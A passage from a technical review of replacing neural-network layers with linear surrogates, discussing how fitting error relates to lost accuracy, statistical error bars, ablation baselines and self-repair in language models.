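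The loss of accuracy varies widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. Increasing the number of replaced modules in Llama-3.1-8B from 12 to 16 lowers accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, only from 82.3% to 81.6%. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, accuracy falls from 64.8% to 39.1%. One possible reason is that an MMLU answer requires the model to connect the text of an option with its letter, which is at a different position.

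Replacing whole layers lowers the average score more than replacing attention alone. With four whole layers replaced, the average is 66.1 for Mistral-7B and 67.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.1 and 70.2 when only four attention modules are replaced. The feed-forward blocks in these layers therefore either matter more than the attention modules or are harder to imitate.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran a test that Whipp's refitting didn't cover, fitting surrogates on one kind of text and measuring perplexity on another. With eight attention modules of Llama-3.1-8B replaced, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.18 when the surrogates were fitted on Wikipedia text and 9.57 when they were fitted on general web text. Deleting eight modules gave about 7.4. Mismatched surrogates also did worse than deletion when fitted on Wikipedia text and tested on web text, and in both directions in Mistral-7B.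 So how much a replacement raises perplexity can depend strongly on the fitting text, even if the ranking of layers doesn't.

### Which patterns recur

The most common pattern is that replacing a middle layer raises perplexity relatively little. This happens in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-2.8B, and among the layers tested in Pythia-410M, replacing the one exactly halfway through the model raises perplexity the least. GPT-2 Large fits the pattern less well. Its smallest increase comes from replacing layer 5 of 36, and the increases are so small for all its layers that the differences hardly matter.

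Several models also have an early layer whose replacement does a lot of harm, but its position varies. Among the layers tested, the most harmful to replace is layer 0 in Pythia-2.8B, layer 2 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and layer 6 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 family, replacing an early layer does little harm in every measured case, including layer 0 of the smallest version, where Whipp's surrogate raised perplexity by 2.6 points from 64.

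The last layers are among the most damaging to replace in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-2.8B, whereas in the small image classifiers replacing the last hidden layer did the least damage. Yet by R² the last layer or block is highly linear in Pythia-160m, llama-160m and Mistral 7B, though not in Qwen2.5-3B.

To explain the U shape, Balogh proposes a general principle that the first layers need nonlinearity to turn tokens into internal features and the last layers need it to turn features into predictions, while the middle layers make small refinements. This describes Pythia-2.8B well. It fits GPT-2 Large less well, because that model must also do both jobs, yet replacing any single feed-forward block with a linear map worsens its performance by at most 3.7%.

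Some of the disagreement must come from the methods, because the papers replace different parts, define R² differently and fit on different amounts of data. But Whipp treated three models the same way and still got three different profiles, so there is probably no rule about depth that holds for transformers in general. Whether one holds for a given architecture is an open question. One could test this by training several copies of the same model from different random starting weights and comparing their profiles. If the copies agree, the architecture and training data largely determine which layers are linear. If they differ as much as GPT-2 and Pythia-160m do, the profile varies by chance between training runs, and researchers would have to measure it for every model.

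## How fitting error becomes lost accuracy

A linear surrogate can fit a block closely and still badly degrade the model. In the first feed-forward block of llama-160m, a surrogate with an R² of 0.96 raises perplexity by 76 points. In TinyLlama, surrogates with an R² below 0.1 raise it by only 3 to 5 points. The harm from an error depends on its size, its direction, and how close the network was to giving a different answer.

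### From an error to a change in loss

Let e = S(x) − F(x) be the surrogate's error on one example. With the rest of the network fixed, the loss on that example is a function of the layer's output, and a Taylor expansion around the original output gives

loss change ≈ g·e + ½ eᵀHe

The gradient g holds the rate at which the loss rises as each output increases. The matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how those rates change. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026), which applies the same expansion to errors in a layer's weights, calls the two terms the slope and the curvature of the loss.

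Suppose a layer has two outputs, g is zero, and H has 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of 1 in the first output adds 0.005 to the loss. An error of 0.1 in the second adds 0.5, a hundred times as much, even though the squared error is a hundred times smaller. R² is calculated from the squared error and the variance of the outputs, without H, so it can't be used to tell harmful errors from harmless ones.

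Least squares fits each output with its own regression, so improving the fit to one output never worsens the fit to another, and giving the outputs fixed weights would leave the best W and b unchanged. Weights matter if they vary between examples, because the surrogate should then fit most closely where errors are most harmful. They also matter if the outputs must share a limited capacity, as in a low-rank map.

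Weighting errors by example can have a large effect. In *GuidedQuant*, Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama-2-7B to about two bits each. When they chose the rounded values to minimize the plain squared error of each layer's outputs, perplexity rose from 5.12 to 23.31. When they multiplied each error by the gradient of the loss for that output and token before squaring it, perplexity rose only to 8.83. Rounding restricts a layer more than linearization does, so weighting might help a linear surrogate less.

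In a language model, the slope term depends partly on which token happens to come next. An error that makes some tokens more probable must make others less probable, so it lowers the loss if one of the first group comes next and raises it otherwise. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, g averages to exactly zero over the tokens that could follow a given context. The expected harm then comes from the curvature term, even though the slope term may be much larger for a single token.

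The expansion is reliable only for small errors, and H is hard to estimate. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits, which raised the loss by 0.100, but they estimated the slope and curvature terms at only 0.0009 and −0.00006. They conclude that the expansion holds only very close to the original weights, but their measurements suggest otherwise. Moving the weights a tenth of the way to their rounded values raised the loss by 0.001, a hundredth of the full change, as a quadratic term predicts. The problem seems to be their estimate of H, which has the wrong sign. Still, there is little reason to trust the expansion for a surrogate that multiplies perplexity several times, and the only safe course is to measure the increase in loss directly.

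### Margins

The surrogate's error affects accuracy only when it changes which class gets the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. If the correct class scores 5 and the runner-up 3, an error that lowers the first score by 0.9 and raises the second by 0.9 leaves the answer unchanged, but an error of 1.1 in each makes the runner-up the answer.

Some of the surrogate's errors can't change the predicted label. In the digit classifier of Sugishita and colleagues, the surrogate predicts 20 activations, and a linear output layer turns them into ten scores. Only the differences between scores affect the label, and nine numbers determine all of those differences. The surrogate could therefore be wrong by any amount in at least 11 independent directions without changing any label.

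This helps explain why Sugishita and colleagues' surrogates classified digits correctly from rough predictions. They show examples in which several of the 20 predicted activations are clearly wrong but the label is right, and they point out that only the largest output counts. The linear surrogate's average prediction error was 6.62. Third-order polynomials reduced it to 2.00, which was still considerable, but they matched the original network's accuracy. With 1,771 radial basis functions, the error fell by another third, to 1.32, but accuracy rose by only 0.34 points.

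Language models also have a margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. It uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of next-token probabilities. Felicio proves that the most probable token can change only if the total variation is at least half the margin. For example, if the top two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, the total variation must be at least 0.15 for the most probable token to change.

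In practice, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio's explanation is that compression disturbs the scores much as random noise would. None of the copies used linear surrogates, and the ratio may not hold for surrogates because their errors depend systematically on the input.

### A close fit that destroys the answer

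A network with two hidden units shows how a good fit can go with complete failure. Its task is XOR, which is to output 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The inputs are never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and a linear surrogate reproduces it exactly. The least-squares fit to h₂ over the four possible inputs is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4.

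| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Surrogate for h₂ | Original output | Output with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2 for h₁ and 0.75 for h₂, and the surrogate's squared errors add up to 0.25. R² is therefore 1 − 0.25/2.75, or about 0.91. But the output is 0.5 for every input, so accuracy falls from 100% to chance. The surrogate's only errors are in h₂. Each is 0.25 in size, and the output layer doubles it to 0.5, which is the distance between each correct output and the threshold.

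*6 deep feedforward networks*, a set of notes on the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, gives the same result for a linear regression fitted directly to XOR, which outputs 1/2 for every input. The results match because, when everything after the replaced layer is linear, inserting the least-squares surrogate turns the network into the best linear fit to its own original outputs.

A worse fit can give better accuracy. Suppose the surrogate keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to zero. R² drops to 0.64, but the outputs are now 0, 1, 1 and 2, so three of the four answers are right with a threshold of 0.5. No linear surrogate can do better, because no straight line separates the two classes.

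A small change to the network gives the converse case. If the output is h₁ alone, the network counts how many inputs are 1. If h₂ is also made ten times as large, its errors dominate the fit, and R² is about 0.68. Yet the network with the surrogate gives exactly the right count every time, because h₂ has no effect on the output.

### Fit and harm in trained networks

The llama-160m block with an R² of 0.96 seems to be a real case of a small but harmful error. Whipp added a few products of input features to its linear surrogate, which raised R² by only 0.002 but reduced the rise in perplexity from 76 points to 43. So about a twentieth of the unexplained variance accounted for nearly a third of the added loss. In block 3, the same addition cut the rise from 40 points to 12.

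Whipp suggests that language models are sensitive to small disturbances in early blocks. That can't be the whole explanation, because replacing GPT-2's block 0 with its surrogate lowers accuracy by only 2.6 points, even though that surrogate has a lower R², 0.79.

The linear surrogate for GPT-2's block 2 has an R² of 0.996 overall, but the median R² for individual outputs is only 0.16. It is unclear how much harm this surrogate does, because Whipp puts it at 0.77 points in the text but lists that figure for block 1 in the results table.

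*Variance Is Not Importance* tests more directly whether the directions with the most variance are the ones the model relies on. It projects GPT-2's activations between blocks 3 and 8 onto the directions in which they vary most and discards the rest. Keeping 8 of the 768 directions preserves about 95% of the variance but raises perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserves about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity is still 145. The projection acts on the residual path rather than on one layer's output, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 may do much less damage.

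The paper explains the result by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. But it finds that sensitivity is about the same in every direction, which would make importance roughly proportional to variance. A more likely explanation is that a few unusual positions, such as the first token of a text, have huge activations that account for most of the variance but carry little information about the other tokens.

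The relationship between fitting error and lost accuracy is simple when the surrogate replaces a whole network and squared error is also the final score. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained networks to predict numbers and fitted a linear map to each network's predictions. The table compares R² against the network's predictions with R² against the true values.

| Task | Surrogate against network | Network against truth | Surrogate against truth |
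|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Concrete strength | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| California house prices | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The surrogate for medical costs matches the network well but predicts the true costs no better than an ordinary linear regression; both reach 0.78. Eshbaugh concludes that the nonlinear part of a network's function matters more than its share of the variance suggests.

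The nonlinear part of the network matters about as much as its share of the variance implies. If the network's errors are unrelated to its inputs, the loss in R² should equal the share of the network's output variance that the surrogate misses, multiplied by the network's R². For medical costs, the predicted loss is 0.08 × 0.87, or 0.07, and the actual loss is 0.08. The predicted and actual losses are 0.29 and 0.28 for concrete, and 0.24 and 0.23 for house prices. A surrogate that reproduces 92% of the variance can still lose everything the network gained over linear regression, because that gain was small.

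### A few tokens carry most of the cost

An average rise in loss can hide very different effects on individual tokens. When Balogh linearized the feed-forward block in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median change in loss per token was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. A rise of 0.45 means the probability of the correct token fell by more than a third.

The worst 5% of tokens therefore add at least 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.023, to the average loss. The average rise for this layer is between 0.016 and 0.025, so these tokens account for nearly all of that rise, or more than all of it. Increases and decreases in loss among the other 95% roughly cancel.

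Balogh tried to exploit this skew with a gate, a small classifier that routes each token to either the surrogate or the original block. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the block's input, trained on labels that mark a token as safe to linearize if its change in loss is at or below the median. Given one token of each kind, the gate ranked them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, gates in the GPT-2 models sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

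Choosing tokens at random would do almost as well as the gate in many layers. Linearizing a single layer for every token raises perplexity by about 2% for most layers of GPT-2 Medium, so linearizing it for a random 40% of tokens should raise perplexity by about 0.8%. Balogh doesn't make this comparison. The Pythia-1B results are better evidence that the gate works. Linearizing layer 0 for every token raises perplexity by 27.1%, so linearizing it for a random 8.2% of tokens should raise perplexity by about 2%. The best gate sent the same share of tokens to the surrogate and raised perplexity by 0.13%.

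A token's identity does little to predict how much the surrogate increases prediction error. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average increase in layer 12 exceeded 0.05 on one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared in a second set, 47 were still above the threshold, and for 40 the surrogate now did better than the original block. The correlation between the increases in the two sets was 0.041, and between Wikipedia and a collection of fiction it was −0.062.

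The evidence is weak for Balogh's conclusion that context decides which tokens need the nonlinearity. In layer 12, a gate that received only the token's embedding scored 0.568 on the ranking test, and one that received only what earlier layers had added scored 0.575. The accuracy lost on each token may be hard to predict from any input to the gate, because the slope term depends on which token comes next.

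Sampling noise probably also made the list stop being useful sooner. Some tokens qualified with only ten occurrences. With a 95th percentile of 0.45, the standard error of an average over ten occurrences is at least 0.03, so many tokens could pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Token identity could therefore still have a small, real effect, but it would explain very little of the variation between single predictions.

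### Choosing a score

A drop in accuracy shows only the net change in correct answers. A drop of 1.40 points on 10,000 images could mean that 140 answers became wrong and none became right, or that 400 became wrong and 260 became right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found many changes in both directions in compressed language models whose accuracy was close to the original. Reporting both counts requires no extra model runs.

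Loss also reflects changes in confidence that don't change the answer, but it can rank surrogates differently from accuracy. In the XOR network, the least-squares surrogate has a mean squared error of 0.25 and chance accuracy, while the one that sets h₂ to zero has an error of 1 and gets three out of four answers right. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found a similar mismatch when they trained networks from very small initial weights. Accuracy rose sharply and began to fall again before the loss had visibly changed. When all the scores are tiny, a slight change can alter their order.

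Agreement is the share of examples on which the altered network gives the same answer as the original. It needs no labels and is well suited to measuring how faithfully a surrogate imitates a layer. KL divergence is a finer measure because it compares the two networks' full sets of output probabilities. It equals the expected rise in loss when the next tokens are drawn from the original model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token actually came next.

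KL divergence works well for comparing layers of one model on one text. Felicio tested pairs of altered models whose rates of changed answers differed by at least 10%. Within one model and text, KL ranked only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it misranked 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

None of these measures shows whether the changes are harmful. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods that gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. On a test of school mathematics problems, one pruned model lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

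Counting errors by class can reveal damage that doesn't show in the overall accuracy. In a test set with 1,000 images of each digit, a drop of 1.40 points could mean 14 more errors on every digit or 140 more on a single one. The second pattern would suggest that the nonlinearity mainly helps recognize that digit. A table of true against predicted labels would also show which digit the altered network confuses it with.

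### Sampling error and repeated runs

A finite test set gives only an estimate of accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for an accuracy p on n independent items as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Accuracy | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
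| 90% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 97% | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Tests with few questions can detect only large drops in accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test, on which a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

The original and altered networks take the same test, so a paired comparison is usually more precise than treating their accuracies as independent. Count the b items that become wrong and the c items that become right. The cost is (b − c)/n, and Miller's formula for paired differences gives a standard error of about

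√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 60 of 10,000 items become wrong and 40 become right. Accuracy falls by 0.20 points, with a paired standard error of 0.10, so the loss is just distinguishable from zero. If both accuracies are near 97% and are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.24 points and the same loss can't be distinguished from zero. With only 1,000 items and the same rates of change, even the paired standard error is 0.32 points.

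Aswani and colleagues report accuracies without these counts, but we can still bound the standard error for their third hidden layer. The original network got 280 of the 10,000 digits wrong, so replacing the layer can have corrected at most 280 answers. The standard error of the 1.40-point drop in accuracy is therefore between 0.12 and 0.26 points, and the drop is clearly not an accident of which test images were used. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to any number of models scored on the same items, so it can compare several layers at once.

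These formulas assume independent items, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, and accounting for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. For perplexity, it is therefore safer to measure the increase caused by the surrogate separately for each document and base the standard error on how much that increase varies between documents.

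Whipp repeated the fits with three random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the trained surrogates and the order of their training data. R² typically varied by no more than 0.001 between seeds, far less than it varied between stretches of text. The variation between seeds also excludes the randomness in training the language model itself.

Capturing that randomness requires repeating the replacement in several separately trained networks, not just adding test images. To compare two layers, researchers should calculate the difference in lost accuracy within each network, then measure how much it varies between networks. If its standard deviation is 1 point, ten networks give a standard error of about 0.32 points. The difference of 0.99 points between the second and third hidden layers of Aswani and colleagues' digit network is more than three standard errors, even without pairing,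 but it could still reverse in another trained network.

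## What a drop in accuracy says about a layer's function

A drop in accuracy describes the network's output. Even if a researcher measures it precisely and finds it again in ten separately trained networks, it takes an argument to turn it into a statement about the layer. The usual argument goes like this:

1. The surrogate is the best one in its family.
2. What the surrogate fails to reproduce is the layer's nonlinear work.
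3. The accuracy lost with the surrogate in place therefore measures how much the network needs that work.
4. So a larger drop means a more complex or more important layer.

Aswani and colleagues go directly from the drop to the layer's complexity, though they offer this only as a hypothesis.

### How far the argument holds

Among maps of the form Wx + b, least squares finds the one with the smallest squared error on the fitting data, but another linear map may preserve more accuracy.

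If there is plenty of fitting data, it is reasonable to treat the surrogate's error as the nonlinear part of a feed-forward block's computation. The surrogate receives the same inputs as the block, so its error is the part of the output that no linear map can predict on those data. This interpretation is weaker for attention, because some of the error comes from inputs that the attention layer receives and the surrogate does not.

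Inferring what the network needs from a drop in accuracy is the most doubtful step, because the size of the drop also depends on whether later layers cancel or magnify the surrogate's errors.

Even in a tiny network, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the replaced layer computes something complex. In the XOR network, accuracy falls to chance because the linear surrogate leaves out a single bend, which is about the simplest nonlinearity possible.

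Part of the argument is still sound. A small drop on held-out data shows that at least one linear map can replace the layer on such data with little loss of accuracy, whatever the reason. If the drop is large, we learn only that one particular surrogate failed. It also seems fair, as a first guess, to compare the drops of layers of the same width in the same network, because many of the other influences are then similar.

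### A layer that is linear and indispensable

A layer can be important without doing anything nonlinear. Take a network that receives two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and has to decide whether x₂ is positive. Its hidden layer outputs

h₁ = ReLU(1 + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁)

and its output layer answers "yes" if h₁ is greater than 1. Neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so the layer only turns the point (x₁, x₂) by 90 degrees and shifts it.

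A linear surrogate copies this layer perfectly, so replacing the layer with it does not lower accuracy. If we delete the layer and let the input pass through, the output layer compares x₁ with 1 instead. It then outputs "no" every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Mean replacement has the same effect, because h₁ is then always exactly 1.

With its existing output layer, the trained network depends completely on the rotation. A different output layer could test x₂ directly and make the rotation unnecessary, but the same is true of any linear layer, because the next matrix multiplication can absorb it. If accuracy doesn't drop when a linear surrogate replaces the layer, the network doesn't need a nonlinear step at this point. That result doesn't show how much the network depends on the layer.

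### Splitting the cost of removal

Measuring the drop under mean replacement as well separates the two kinds of dependence:

drop with mean replacement = drop with the linear surrogate + accuracy the linear part restores

The last term is the accuracy with the surrogate minus the accuracy with the mean, so the equation is true by definition. The table applies it to four invented layers of a network whose original accuracy is 97%.

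| Invented layer | Accuracy with mean | Accuracy with surrogate | Drop with mean | Drop with surrogate | Restored by linear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 96% | 85 | 1 | 84 |
| B | 95% | 96% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 37% | 57% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 90% | 82% | 7 | 15 | −8 |

Accuracy drops by 1 point when the surrogate replaces either layer A or layer B. Layer A is essential to the network, but a linear map can reproduce nearly all of its contribution, while layer B contributes very little. The surrogate's result alone doesn't reveal this difference. Layer C matters a great deal, and this surrogate can't reproduce most of its contribution.

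In layer D, the surrogate lowers accuracy more than a constant does. On the fitting data, its squared error can't be larger than the mean's, because the mean is a linear surrogate with W = 0. So either the surrogate overfits, or its smaller errors lie in directions that reduce accuracy more. The 15-point drop would then be a poor measure of how much the network depends on D's nonlinearity, since replacing D's output with its average lowers accuracy by only 7 points.

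For language models, the same equation works with the average loss. Percentage rises in perplexity don't add up in this way, because they multiply.

The split also depends on which part one restores first. The equation starts from the mean and adds the linear part first. One could instead keep only the nonlinear remainder, by replacing the output y with mean(y) + y − S(x). In the XOR network, this remainder alone gives the right answer every time, so the linear part is dispensable there even though it accounts for 91% of the variance. In another network, either part might be enough to determine the label, so that accuracy would stay the same unless both were removed, in which case the layer's whole contribution to accuracy would be lost. If accuracy does not drop with the linear surrogate, the linear part is therefore sufficient, but the nonlinear part may still carry the same useful information.

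### Three further controls

Replacing the layer with the identity, which passes the input through unchanged, tests whether the layer needs to transform its input. If this control preserves accuracy as well as the linear surrogate does, the fitted matrix is no more useful than copying the input. In a residual network, the control means setting the layer's contribution to zero. It works in a perceptron only if the layer's input and output have the same width.

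One can test whether the fitted weights matter by replacing the surrogate with a random matrix whose outputs have the same mean and overall variance as the layer's. If the network stays accurate with the random matrix, it would stay accurate with almost any surrogate, so the fitted one's success is little evidence that the layer is close to linear.

The third control is a surrogate trained on the final loss, though it can learn things the layer never did. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) examines the closely related problem of connecting parts of two different networks with a fitted map. It describes maps fitted to the final output as a potentially too lenient test, because they can exploit irregularities in how the later layers reach a decision. Maps fitted to match activations can be too strict a test, because the fit ignores which directions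 matter to the later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes fitting the map to reproduce the activations of all the layers from the connection up to the one before the output. A surrogate could be fitted the same way, and the resulting drop in accuracy should be easier to interpret than with either extreme.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests connecting a trained map to a randomly initialized network to estimate how much the map learns by itself. To apply this to a surrogate, one would randomize the layers before it and retrain it on the final loss. If accuracy were still high, the surrogate's success with the trained layers would be weak evidence about what the replaced layer did.

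### Deleting and resetting layers

Older experiments with cruder replacements show that the result depends strongly on the architecture and on what takes the layer's place. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers or blocks from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer version of VGG, an image classifier without residual connections, reduced accuracy to chance. They also tested a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks, where deleting a block left its residual path in place. Deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference, but deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution did modest harm. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results.

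Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. The signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. Path counting can't fully explain the contrast, since deleting a resolution-reducing block also removes half the paths but lowers accuracy more than deleting other blocks does. How much a block changes its input probably matters as well.

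In a deep residual network, a small drop in accuracy from a linear surrogate is weaker evidence that the layer is linear than it would be in a plain network. Deleting a layer from VGG lowers accuracy, so a surrogate that preserves accuracy there must replace some of what the layer contributes. In the 110-layer residual network, deleting a block preserves accuracy, so a surrogate that did the same would provide almost no evidence that the block is linear.

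*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) kept the layer but replaced its trained weights, either with the random weights it had before training or with new random weights from the same distribution. In a digit classifier with three 256-unit ReLU layers and a linear output layer, new random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring the initial weights seriously reduced accuracy when done to the first layer, but left it about the same when done to any one of the others.

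So the same layer looks dispensable in one test and indispensable in the other. A layer reset to its initial weights still multiplies by a matrix and applies a ReLU, and the later layers adapted during training to a layer that started from those weights. The reset therefore measures what training added to the layer, not what the nonlinearity contributes, and a linear surrogate could still do badly in place of a layer that passes the reset test. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relationship between how far a layer's weights had moved and how well the network tolerated the reset, so small weight changes alone don't explain the result.

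How much a reset lowers accuracy also depends on the network's spare capacity. Accuracy fell less in wider networks, and it fell more in networks trained on CIFAR-10 than in networks trained on digits. The table shows the error of several residual networks before and after resetting one block. The averages exclude the first block of each stage (a run of blocks with the same image resolution).

| Task | Network | Original error | Average error after resetting one block |
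|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% |

On both tasks, a reset lowers accuracy several times as much in the 50-layer network as in the 152-layer one. This is probably because each block in ResNet-152 does a smaller share of the computation, not because its blocks compute simpler functions. Accuracy drops are therefore a poor basis for comparing the complexity of layers across networks of different depth or tasks of different difficulty.

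### The choice of constant

Deletion and mean replacement both remove all information about the input, but they can raise perplexity by different amounts. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that skipping the last feed-forward block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing the block's output with its average raised it by 4.51. Mean replacement did more harm even though the average is closer to the true outputs in squared error than zero is.

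The paper concludes that the block's value comes from how its output varies from token to token. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why replacing the output with its average is worse than skipping the block. Perhaps a few positions with huge activations dominate the average, making it a poor fit for almost all ordinary tokens. Whatever the cause, the choice of baseline changes the decomposition. If a linear surrogate for this block raised perplexity by 2, its linear part would restore 2.51 points relative to the mean but only 1.05 relative to skipping.

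Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using gradient descent to find the constant that changes the model's predictions least. Their argument starts from two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information that makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any training example.

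Replacing a layer's output with any constant removes all the information the output carried about the input, so if one constant does more harm than another, the excess must come from spoofing. A random replacement drawn independently of the input also removes all that information. Its expected harm is an average of the harm done by constants, so it can't be less than that of the least harmful constant, and any excess must again come from spoofing.

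Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) and feed-forward blocks. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling, which inserts the component's output from another, randomly chosen sentence.

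The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced components' outputs with those from nearly identical sentences containing different names, which should mislead the later layers less. The ranking by harm from the best constant had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Deleting components can therefore give a quite different ranking from replacing them with their means. The correlation doesn't prove that the best constant gives the right order, because the reference is only another form of ablation.

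The mean, which is the least-squares constant, did three times as much harm as the best constant. A least-squares matrix might also do much more harm than the best matrix, though nobody seems to have measured this for linear surrogates in the same way. The two cases aren't quite parallel, because a matrix trained on the final loss can learn much more new behaviour than a constant can. Using the best constant and the loss-trained matrix together in the decomposition guarantees that the restored accuracy, measured as a reduction in loss, isn't negative on the training data, because constants are a special case of linear maps.

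### Later layers can compensate

A layer can contribute a lot even when replacing it lowers accuracy only slightly, because later layers may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measured the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's top next token.

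Because of the residual connections, the final logit is a sum of contributions from all the layers, apart from a normalization factor, so one can measure how each later layer's contribution changes after the replacement. When McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention module, a later attention module often contributed more. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. At middle depths, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a module that contributes 1.0 to the logit would thus lower the final logit by only about 0.3.

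Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, causes this backup behaviour. McGrath and colleagues found the behaviour in a model they had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They warn that a component may be important even if ablating it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair on ordinary text and when they replaced only single attention heads. Averaged over a million tokens in Pythia-1B, the repair was incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

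Part of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for around 30% of the repair. Least-squares surrogates could trigger it too, since their outputs vary less than the original layer's.

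More recent evidence suggests that layers respond to one another even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of language models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Mistral, a layer's contribution tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling the previous layer's contribution in the next layer's input strengthened this opposition. When they removed that contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the model. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that don't occur in normal use.

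Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in the directions where the previous layer contributes most. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. After one more layer, a response of −1 cancels an error e in the surrogate's output (e − e = 0), while a response of 0.5 increases it to 1.5e. Two surrogates with the same squared error could therefore cause very different drops in accuracy. This mechanism can't explain why surrogates do so little harm in most GPT-2 layers, because the researchers didn't find it in GPT-2.

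None of these studies used linear surrogates. A surrogate disturbs the network less than ablation does, so there may be less to repair, but later layers could repair a similar share of it. If later layers do compensate, a small drop in accuracy still shows that the network can work without the layer's nonlinearity, but it understates what the nonlinearity contributed in the intact network.

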